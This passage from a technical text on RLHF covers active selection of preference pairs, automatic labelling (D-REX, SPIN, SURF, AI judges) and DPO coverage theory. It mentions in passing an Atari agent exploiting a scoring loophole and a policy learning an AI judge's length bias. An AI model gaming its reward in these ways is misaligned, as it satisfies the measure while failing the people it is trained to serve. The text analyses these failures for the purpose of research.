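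The tenfold saving reflects both online training and selection by disagreement, because the offline baseline sampled every response from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that chose two of the 16 responses at random. Selecting by disagreement did better, but they published that comparison only as curves. They also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons. This is much weaker evidence than the tenfold figure because it extends the offline curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times the largest number tested.

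The two studies used nearly the same disagreement rule but got different results. The language model in the 2024 study never changed, so it kept producing poor candidates, while the policy in the 2026 study improved as it learned, leaving fewer poor responses to ask about. This plausibly explains the difference, but the 2026 study did not include double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show which rule is better for a changing policy.

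Researchers also disagree about whether to ask about close pairs or clearly different ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative because they are the most ambiguous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It matched or exceeded the results of datasets built without active selection, with as little as one sixth of the annotations.

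It can make sense to compare either close pairs or clearly different ones, depending on what the data is for. With a score gap of 0.2, people prefer the better response 55% of the time, and it takes about 270 answers to have a 95% chance that the majority is right. With a gap of 2, three answers are enough. A reward model that must rank every response correctly therefore needs most of its answers for the close pairs. When training a policy, mistaking a response for one that is 0.2 better does little harm, and pairs with a clear contrast may be more useful.

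*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice of pairs with a two-stage selection rule, at equal budgets, for DPO on fresh responses. The rule first considers the policy's uncertainty and then filters pairs by the difference in predicted reward. Random choice was hard to beat, which is a reason for caution about selection rules. Selection may add little when a strong model's fresh responses already provide a rich set of pairs.

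Active selection can also be combined with automatic labels. In *CoAct* (2026), people judge the selected pairs and the model labels others itself.

A developer can sensibly test a selection method by running a pilot in which half the pairs are chosen at random. Even if selection works better, the developer should keep some random pairs to measure the reward model's accuracy. Which response is better is unusually uncertain in selected pairs, so the model's accuracy on them will usually understate its accuracy on ordinary responses.

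### Getting candidates that differ

No selection rule can find a useful pair if all the candidates are alike. Two samples from one model are often alike because training reduces the diversity of its outputs, as described earlier. They also tend to make the same factual claims, so random sampling changes the wording more than the content.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water expresses positive or negative sentiment. Among 16 responses, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral." A person can judge either pair in seconds, but only their judgment of the second pair shows which answer is right.

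The simplest remedy is to generate more candidates, since computer time is usually cheaper than human time. In the earlier example with three responses, only about 10 of 500 random pairs contain the best one. If the policy generates 16 candidates per question, the candidates include the best response for about 74 of the 500 questions, and with 100 candidates, for about 317. These are upper limits on how many pairs will contain the best response, because the selection rule may not pick it.

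More randomness in sampling also helps. Asghari and colleagues sampled each token from the five most probable when collecting comparisons, but always took the most probable when testing the policy. But too much randomness produces mistakes that the final policy would never make.

Varying the prompt can change the content more. The developer might add a request for a cautious answer to one copy of the prompt and a direct answer to another, then show people both responses under the original prompt. If an added instruction raises the chance of the best response from 1% to 20%, and each pair contains one ordinary and one instructed response, about 103 of 500 pairs will contain the best response and a different one. The developer can also ask the model to write several answers in one pass, each different from the ones before. This discourages repetition directly, but the model may produce differences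 that nobody cares about.

Responses from different models differ in knowledge and style as well as wording. Sun and colleagues found that some policies learn more at first from other models' responses than from their own. But if the stronger model also uses more headings, the reward model may learn to reward headings. Including pairs with both responses from the same model makes this less likely.

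Agents that act step by step need to show varied behaviour before people start comparing their clips. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so its clips give people little to choose between. Lee and colleagues therefore first trained the robot without human feedback, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it had already visited. The reward for a state $s$ was $\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$, where $s^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the visited states. This widens coverage without demonstrations, although many of the new states may be irrelevant to the task.

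### What people can judge

The calculations above assume that every question is equally easy to answer, but the pairs that would inform a reward model most may be the hardest to judge. Suppose the learner assigns a 50% probability to people preferring either of two responses, and the comparison is so difficult that people choose the wrong one 30% of the time. Their answer provides 0.12 bits of information. If the learner assigns an 80% probability to one response in an easier pair, and people err only 5% of the time, their answer provides 0.49 bits, about four times as much. The easier question is probably quicker to answer too.

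A selection rule should therefore estimate how often people will err on each kind of pair, and divide the expected information by the time an answer takes. A pilot in which several people judge the same pairs can provide both the error rates and the answer times, but simulated judges can't replace it. The simulated judges in the two Google studies were less consistent on near-ties, but they did not become less reliable when behaviour was unfamiliar or a response was long.

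People may also be unable to compare some pairs. Christiano and colleagues kept ties in the dataset, with equal weight on both clips, but discarded pairs that people could not compare. A rule that favours strange behaviour could use much of the question limit on such pairs. If people reject 30% of the selected pairs, 1,000 questions provide only 700 comparisons. The developer should still record the rejected pairs, because they show where people need more context or better instructions.

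More context can make a comparison possible. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on human comparisons never learned to get past the first level, perhaps because people found short clips of the game confusing. Christiano and colleagues found that people shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, so they used the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips gave more information per question but less per frame.

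### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Even a person who understands both clips may judge them by what the agent would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a shorter route along a cliff or a longer, safe one. The cliff route is better for an excellent driver and worse for one that sometimes swerves.

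Their model replaces the reward of a clip $\sigma$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)$, where $A$ is the advantage of an action, meaning how much more reward the person expects after that action than from the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. This expectation depends on the policy the person imagines the agent will follow.

Suppose a risky action leads to a state where the agent wins 10 points with probability $q$ and otherwise loses 10, while a safe action earns nothing. The risky action is worth $20q-10$. A person who believes $q$ is 0.9 values it at 8 and prefers it. If the trained agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the risky action is actually worth −4. Collecting more answers from people with the same belief would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong choice.

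In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid with two cliffs. The agent sometimes acted at random, and the simulated judge assumed a rate of random actions that could be right or wrong. The table shows the trained policy's average return.

| Rate assumed by the judge | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
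| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the true rate was 10%, assuming a perfect agent worked better. The paper stresses the danger of that assumption, but here it made results worse by only 0.4 to 1.1 points when the agent was unreliable. Underestimating a reliable agent made them worse by 4 to 6 points.

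In an experiment with real people, one group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

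The researchers recommend telling judges about the agent's known limitations and showing them recent examples of its behaviour throughout data collection. This fits well with collecting comparisons in rounds, since judges could watch a few randomly chosen attempts by the current policy, including failures, before each round. Random choice matters because clips picked for disagreement would misrepresent how the agent normally behaves.

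## Producing comparisons without asking people

A good selection rule makes each human answer more informative but still requires people to answer. For many pairs, developers can infer which option people would prefer. They can rank a demonstration above a worse attempt, use a reward model to label new pairs when its confidence is high, or have another AI model judge them. All three methods produce comparisons of behaviour that nobody has judged. Each method's labels are only as reliable as the assumption behind them, and that assumption tends to be weakest for unfamiliar behaviour, where extra coverage would be most valuable.

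### Ranking behaviour by added noise

Even a mediocre player usually does better than someone pressing buttons at random. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses this fact to generate comparisons. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), has five steps.

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
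2. Run this clone at several noise levels. At a level of 25%, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Rank each trajectory above every trajectory with more noise.
4. Train a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward.

For each Atari game, the researchers trained a clone on ten demonstrations and ran it 20 times at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. Any two trajectories with different noise levels form a pair, which gives 4,000 labelled pairs without any human judgements.

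The new policy can outperform the demonstrator because the reward model learns what changes as the noise falls. If less noisy play destroys more enemies, the model may predict that destroying more than any trajectory in the data is even better. This prediction is right only if the trend continues beyond the covered behaviour. In the feeding example, suppose the demonstrator always stops the spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth and noisy attempts stop further away. The false reward $-z$ then fits the ranking perfectly, and a policy trained on that reward would push the spoon past the mouth.

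The demonstrators in the experiments were partly trained agents, not people. The table shows scores for six of the nine tasks.

| Task | Demonstrator's average | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 35 | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
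| Pong | 4 | 14 | 9 | −10 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. But these scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse, and the Q\*bert agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. To check whether D-REX had merely learned to stay alive, Brown and colleagues also trained agents on a constant reward for every step. D-REX did better than these agents in every game except Pong.

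### When noise is a poor guide

In the D-REX experiments, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. How fast it falls depends on the task, though, and the labels don't record this. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what goes wrong with three trajectories, whose learned rewards are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ in order of increasing noise. With $r_1$ and $r_3$ held fixed, the training loss depends on $r_2$ through

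$$\log\left(1+e^{r_2-r_1}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{r_3-r_2}\right),$$

which is smallest when $r_2$ is exactly halfway between the other two. The result is the same whether the middle trajectory had 1% noise or 50%. Human comparisons would avoid this, because people disagree more often about close pairs and so reveal how far apart the options are. Automatic labels always favour the less noisy trajectory, however small the difference in quality.

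The paper's own method, SSRR, estimates a rough reward from the demonstrations. It then fits an S-shaped curve to show how that reward falls with noise, and trains the final reward model to match the curve. On three simulated robots, the final reward had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true reward. The correlations for standard D-REX were 0.85 on HalfCheetah, 0.62 on a four-legged robot and −0.02 on Hopper.

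The Hopper failure came mainly from the clips. SSRR had a correlation of −0.05 with clips from the same kind of cloned policy, but D-REX's correlation rose to 0.80 with clips from a policy trained with a stronger imitation method. A developer whose clone performs badly should therefore improve it before changing the ranking rule.

SSRR was also tested on a small set of human demonstrations. People guided a robot arm through five weak topspin strokes in table tennis, and the trained robot returned the ball 32% faster on average. That average covers only its successful strokes, which were 75% of its attempts.

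Adding noise also fails to produce the worst behavior. It can make a cloned policy as bad as a random one but no worse, while a robot that walks steadily backwards does worse than one that twitches randomly, as *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out. A reward model trained without examples of backward walking may misjudge it.

If a dataset has many demonstrators of different skill, their differences can replace artificial noise. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Skilled demonstrators take good actions more often, so these predictions help separate good actions from bad ones. The data alone can't show which group is good, but an expert can identify it by answering a few questions. In simulated tasks, the method did about as well as methods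 trained only on the optimal demonstrations, even when only 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal. It assumes that all demonstrators share the same good and bad habits and differ only in how often they show each.

### Ranking demonstrations above the model's own answers

For a language model, random tokens would produce gibberish, and a comparison between gibberish and a good answer teaches almost nothing. The model's ordinary answers are more useful as the worse option. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN that works this way. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt in the demonstration data. The next model is then trained to prefer the demonstrated answer $y$, by minimising the average of

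$$\log\left(1+e^{-u}\right), \qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}.$$

This is the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred response and the previous round's model as the reference policy. As in the rounds of human feedback described earlier, the labels change with the policy, but nobody has to supply them.

In one example, the prompt was a question about how people in Southampton commute. The starting model made up precise figures, such as 55% of commuters going by car. The demonstration answer was that current data was not available and that buses had historically been the most popular choice. After one round of training, the model's answer contained no percentages. The starting model had already trained on the full set of demonstrations, so imitation alone had not stopped it from making up figures.

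With unlimited data and perfect training, each round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time and the expert gives it 80% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, successive rounds raise the policy's share to 17%, 47%, 65% and 73%. The share approaches 80% but never passes it, so SPIN cannot surpass the demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the result as a demonstration-level policy. The formula also shows how rounds can become unstable: with $\beta$ below 0.5, each round overshoots by more than the error it was correcting.

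In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for four rounds on 50,000 of the demonstrations it had already seen. Its average on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2, including 2.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Further fine-tuning on the full set of demonstrations added less than a point. After the first round, the model did about as well as one trained with DPO on 62,000 new pairs judged by GPT-4. At the \$0.67 per comparison used earlier, 62,000 human judgements would have cost about \$41,500.

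The paper calls the demonstrations human-annotated, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows a small model catching up with a stronger one, and the result may differ when people write the demonstrations.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later reran SPIN on the same starting model with ten tests and found smaller, less steady gains. It compared SPIN with its own variant, T-SPIN, which also ranks the current model's answers above those of the original model.

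| Average score after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

The starting model scored 38.6. Fine-tuning on the same 50,000 demonstrations gave 40.7, and fine-tuning on all 200,000 gave 42.0. SPIN's best score was therefore only slightly higher than that of fine-tuning on the same data, while T-SPIN beat fine-tuning on four times as much. However, two of the ten tests, grade-school mathematics and following precise instructions, account for almost 90% of T-SPIN's gain.

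The researchers attribute SPIN's later decline to the model's answers becoming so similar to the demonstrations that ranking one above the other is arbitrary. The comparison with the original model's answers stays meaningful for longer.

SPIN treats the demonstration as better than the model's answer, which can be wrong long before the model matches the demonstrator. For example, a spreadsheet user can add five cells with SUM(A1:A5) or A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. If the demonstration uses one and the model the other, SPIN penalises a correct answer. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) reports that ordinary SPIN fails at writing formulas for this reason, and proposes running the formulas to tell real errors from differences in style. Creative writing and advice have no such check. The automatic labels in the Atari study had the same weakness, since they favoured a demonstrator in Breakout who had missed the best strategy.

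### Labels from a confident reward model

A developer with some human comparisons can use them to label more pairs, which is called pseudo-labelling. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied this to simulated robots.

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons collected so far.
2. Draw unlabelled pairs of clips from the robot's past behaviour and predict which clip in each pair people would prefer.
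3. Keep a prediction only if its probability exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task.
4. Train the reward model on the real labels and the predicted ones together, and repeat as new clips and labels arrive.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a score gap of 4.6, and 0.999 requires a gap of 6.9. SURF therefore adds only pairs whose scores from the reward model already differ widely. Lowering the threshold to 0.95, a gap of 2.9, made performance worse.

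SURF also trims both clips in a labelled pair to the same shorter length, starting at random points, and keeps the label. People would usually give the same answer about slightly trimmed clips, but trimming can remove the reason for the label, for example if one robot drops a cup in the last frame.

On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match a robot trained on the true reward. The method it builds on had needed 2,500 in an earlier study. At three to five seconds per comparison, the difference is two to three hours of human time. On a walking task, both pseudo-labels and trimming helped, and SURF's advantage was largest with only 50 or 100 comparisons.

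A scripted teacher that never made mistakes supplied all the labels. According to a survey by Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the method underlying SURF does well only when labels are free of errors. If people supplied the labels, the first reward model would reflect some of their mistakes, and pseudo-labels could spread them.

Confidence is also a poor test of correctness outside the covered behaviour. Suppose the feeding robot's reward model has learned $-z$, and two new clips show the spoon 1 centimetre and 20 centimetres behind the mouth. The model scores the second clip 19 higher, so its confidence is far above 0.999. SURF would accept this wrong label, and training on it would raise the model's confidence further. A wrong label with a smaller score gap might have failed the threshold. Pseudo-labels are therefore safest for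 behaviour similar to what people have already compared, and the developer should check a sample of them by hand.

A simpler version predicts labels without a confidence threshold. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a regression model on early answers and used its predictions in place of some later ones. This reduced the number of answers needed by up to 30% without much loss of reward, again with simulated people.

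### AI judges

An AI judge adds information that the reward model lacks. A language model trained on a large amount of text may recognise an invented citation even if no human comparison contains one. The developer gives the judge the prompt, both responses and written criteria, then asks which response is better. The developer can ask again with the responses in the opposite order to check whether the judge favours a position, and drop pairs on which the answer changes. The remaining labels can be used to train a reward model or to run DPO, just as human labels are.

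In the SPIN experiment, training on 62,000 AI-judged pairs worked about as well as one round of SPIN. SPIN did better in its second round but had reached its limit by the fourth. AI-judged pairs don't have the same limit, because the judge can prefer a response that is better than any demonstration.

Systematic errors in the judge's labels are harder to correct than random ones. If the judge mislabels a random 10% of pairs, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, and collecting more labels reduces the effect of the errors. But if the judge prefers longer answers, additional labels will have the same bias, and the policy will learn to write at length.

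As with a reward model, comparing a judge's choices with people's on a random sample can miss a weakness on rare responses. If 1% of pairs contain an invented citation, a sample of 400 has about four of them, too few to show that the judge is guessing on such pairs. If training then made invented citations common, the judge would be guessing on a large share of the pairs.

### Dividing pairs between people and models

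People can label the pairs on which an AI judge is weakest. Suppose a developer has 8,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 unusual ones. The judge is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs and 60% of the unusual ones, while people are right on 95% of each kind.

| Who labels the pairs | Human labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge only | 0 | 84% |
| People label 2,000 random pairs | 2,000 | 86% |
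| People label the 2,000 unusual pairs | 2,000 | 91% |
| People only | 10,000 | 95% |

Sending people the right 2,000 pairs gains seven points over using the judge alone, while sending them a random 2,000 gains two. But the developer has to know which pairs are unusual. The judge's own confidence misses pairs where the judge is confidently wrong, as SURF's threshold does. Disagreement between several judges from different developers is a somewhat safer guide. It also helps to send people all pairs from certain categories, such as medical advice, rare languages and any behaviour that has recently become more common in the policy's responses. A random sample of the remaining pairs should go to people too, because nothing else will reveal a category nobody thought of.

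*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on a curated set of 26 million. People verified part of the data, and language models used those judgements as guidance to label far more. At the paper's estimate of \$0.10 to \$0.70 per human judgement, having people label all 26 million pairs would have cost between \$2.6 million and \$18 million. The size of such a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage, however. If the language models misjudge a kind of response that people did not check, the error may appear in thousands of pairs.

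### What developers use now

A third source of feedback is a program that tests answers and rewards correct ones directly, without people or an AI judge. This is possible in much of mathematics and coding. Such a test gives the right result even on a solution unlike any seen before, which no judge trained on comparisons can guarantee. But it covers only the property it tests, so a program can confirm that code passes its tests but not that a colleague could understand it.

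Open recipes such as Tülu 3 combine several of these sources. The leading laboratories don't publish their own proportions.

Human judgement still plays a large part. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports on internal documents about contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Some projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the responses, for example for flattering the user. No program can easily check for flattery, and an AI judge may have the same fault.

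### Raters who use AI

According to the same report, several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. One contractor admitted it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. The report establishes that the problem exists but not how large it is, because the contractors were anonymous and Cox gives no figure for the share of labels affected.

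The instructions for reviewers suggest that AI use is hard to detect. They forbid AI detection tools as unreliable and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work, including signs such as repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in written feedback. A person who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and clicks on its choice leaves no text to examine.

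A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Copying an AI judge can distort the labels more than either. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, but the usual chatbots all choose B. If a fifth of the raters copy a chatbot, only 48% of the labels are for A, so the majority label is wrong. If a fifth choose at random instead, 58% are for A, and if a fifth deliberately pick the response they think is worse, 56% are.

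Comparing raters with each other would hardly reveal that some were copying a chatbot's answers. If two honest raters agree 70% of the time, and each agrees with the chatbot equally often, then having a fifth of raters copy it raises average agreement only to about 71%. But the copying would make an AI judge look better than it is. If the judge is the same model as the chatbot and agrees with honest raters 70% of the time, it would agree with 76% of these labels. A developer might then replace people with the judge because of a score inflated by the judge's own answers.

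Developers should therefore not assume that a person made the judgement behind a label bought as "human". They can include test pairs where experts agree on the better response but common chatbots choose the other one. A rater who keeps making the chatbots' mistakes is probably copying them. Repeating a few pairs with the two responses swapped catches people who click at random. For the few hundred comparisons used to evaluate an AI judge, it is worth paying for supervised sessions where raters have no access to AI, because every decision about how far to trust the judge depends on those labels.

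## Training a policy when coverage is incomplete

No method of collecting comparisons covers all behaviour, so developers have to train with gaps. The training method partly determines which gaps do harm. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy during training and penalises those that stray from the reference policy. DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset, so the loss doesn't measure what else the policy has become likely to write.

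### Global and local coverage

In 2024, Song and colleagues proved theorems about this difference, using the coverage ratio $C$ with the reference policy as the data source. As before, global coverage requires a small $C$ for every candidate policy. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Both theorems rest on the same inequality. Let $e$ be the typical (root mean square) error in the learned score gap between two responses from the reference policy. The trained policy's reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, then falls short of the best possible by at most

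$$C\,e.$$

The trained policy maximizes the learned scores, so it can do worse than the best policy only if those scores are wrong about the gap between the two policies' responses. Each policy may give a response up to $C$ times as often as the reference policy does. If the mean squared error in the gap is $e^2$ on pairs of responses from the reference policy, it is therefore at most $C^2e^2$ on pairs with one response from each of the two policies, and the loss in reward is at most $Ce$. If $e$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 2, the loss is at most 0.2. If $C$ is 80, the bound is 8, which is useless when rewards run from 0 to 1.

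Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage because developers usually clip or normalise the reward model's scores. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, training with a KL penalty of $\beta$ can multiply the probability of a response by at most $e^{2R/\beta}$. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most $2R/\beta$, so the data doesn't have to cover policies further away. DPO has no separate reward model to clip, and its implied score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ up to a constant, can grow without limit for a response missing from the data.

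The local guarantee can still be very weak. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20 and a response's probability may grow by a factor of 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the KL divergence does not by itself keep the coverage ratio small.

### A leak that the DPO loss does not register

To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues constructed a case with three possible responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the first two with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. All true rewards are 0 and $\beta$ is 1, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. Now suppose DPO's score for each of the first two responses is too low by 0.1. The trained policy gives each of them with probability

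$$0.5 \times e^{-0.1} \approx 0.452.$$

The third response is the only one left, so it gets the remaining probability of 0.095. The scores are accurate to within 0.1 on everything the data covers, yet about one time in ten the policy gives a response that nobody has judged. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because the reference policy never gives that response.

This leak does not change the DPO loss. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared responses have changed relative to each other, and both have fallen by the same factor. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 would also have the same loss. With reinforcement learning, the third response would keep a probability of zero, like the missing actions in the earlier example with 50 actions.

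The KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, which real language models never do. If that probability were one in a million, the same leak would cause a KL divergence of only about 1. The practical effect depends on whether the third response is harmless or dangerous.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, 2025) doubt that DPO would ever output such a policy. Their doubt seems justified in this example, because training starts from the reference policy, where the loss is already as low as it can be. The proof shows only that the loss allows the leak. But Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 unrelated responses and comparisons for only half of them, and DPO did raise the average probability of the half without comparisons.

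Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a guarantee for DPO and similar methods that requires coverage of only the best policy. The two results are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues assume that no policy gives a response a probability near zero, and they measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the best policy's responses. By that measure, the leaking policy is only 0.1 away from the best one, because it still gives the good responses nearly as often as it should, and most of what it does the rest of the time doesn't affect the measure. The other, stricter measure is better for a developer who worries about rare harmful responses.

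### When every response is covered and DPO still fails

Song and colleagues also proved that global coverage is sufficient for DPO if the learned scores are accurate on the data. Gopalan and colleagues showed that this condition can fail because a language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it can't set each response's probability independently.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so the coverage ratio can't exceed 3. The policy being trained has a single parameter, and raising the probability of the middle response lowers that of the best one. The table shows the result of DPO with $\beta = 1$ and unlimited comparisons, nearly all of one kind.

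| Pairs compared | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Middle and worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Middle and best | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |

When most pairs compare the middle response with the worst, DPO fits them by raising the probability of the middle response. The probability of the best response falls, even though the data contain no evidence against it, and the trained policy ends up worse than the reference policy. Reinforcement learning with accurate rewards would have moved the policy's parameter in the opposite direction. DPO's result therefore depends on how often each pair appears as well as whether it appears.

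The researchers' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable score, so the policy no longer has to distort its probabilities to fit every comparison. A penalty stops the extra scores from absorbing information that the policy could use. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of general comparisons labelled by AI, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO.

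### Adding samples that nobody labels

Song and colleagues proposed a different repair, called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own responses:

$$\text{maximise}\quad -L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. The current policy then generates new responses to some prompts, and a penalty lowers the probability of those that have become much more likely than they were under the reference policy. Nobody has to judge the new responses, because the penalty depends only on the two policies. In the three-response example, the third response would appear in about one sample in ten, and the penalty would reduce its probability again.

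The main experiment used Reddit summaries and the small Pythia models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Parameters | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO produced better summaries while staying closer to the reference policy. It still had a lower win rate than the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, so controlling the KL divergence does not account for all of reinforcement learning's advantage. On general chat with Llama 3 8B, HyPO's length-corrected win rate was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%. That comparison is harder to interpret, because HyPO also had a penalty for long answers, and it took 18 hours to train, compared with three for DPO.

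These results date from 2024 and concern small models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Later work also labels the new samples, and collecting feedback in rounds improves coverage in a way that an unlabelled penalty cannot. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adds an exploration bonus to a DPO-style loss. Its online guarantee no longer depends on the original dataset's coverage, but the method requires new preference labels in every iteration.

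*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the abbreviation HyPO for a newer method, Hybrid-DPO, which addresses a different problem. DPO measures progress relative to the reference policy, which can favour the worse response. Suppose the reference policy is ten times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, and training reduces this to twice as likely. Under DPO this counts as a large improvement, so learning from this pair slows even though the policy still favours the wrong response. Hybrid-DPO uses the reference policy only for pairs where that policy does not favour the rejected response.

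### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

Another approach is to assume the worst about whatever the data leaves uncertain. Suppose response A has an estimated score of 0.70, give or take 0.05, based on 100 judgements, and response B has an estimated score of 0.90, give or take 0.40, based on two. Ordinary training favours B because its estimate is higher, but a pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.65 and 0.50, and picks A.

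*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism reduces the requirement from coverage of every policy to coverage of one good policy. Whatever a pessimistic method picks has a lower limit of at least 0.65, and A is worth at most 0.75, so the method can lose no more than 0.10 by not picking A. Errors about other responses don't matter as long as the ranges are right. If B really is worth 0.90, though, the method misses it. Optimism, described earlier as a rule for choosing comparisons, instead steers the policy towards responses that the data doesn't cover. A developer can use optimism to decide what people should judge next and pessimism to train the policy that the public will use.

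Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to comparisons. Their method keeps every reward model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It scores each policy by its lowest reward relative to a baseline under any of these models, then chooses the policy with the highest score. The baseline is necessary because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

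In the feeding robot example, the rewards $-z$ and $-|z|$ fit the comparisons equally well, where $z$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth. The baseline is a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth.

| Final position | Gain under $-z$ | Gain under $-\lvert z\rvert$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm in front | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the mouth | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 20 cm behind | +25 | −15 | −15 |

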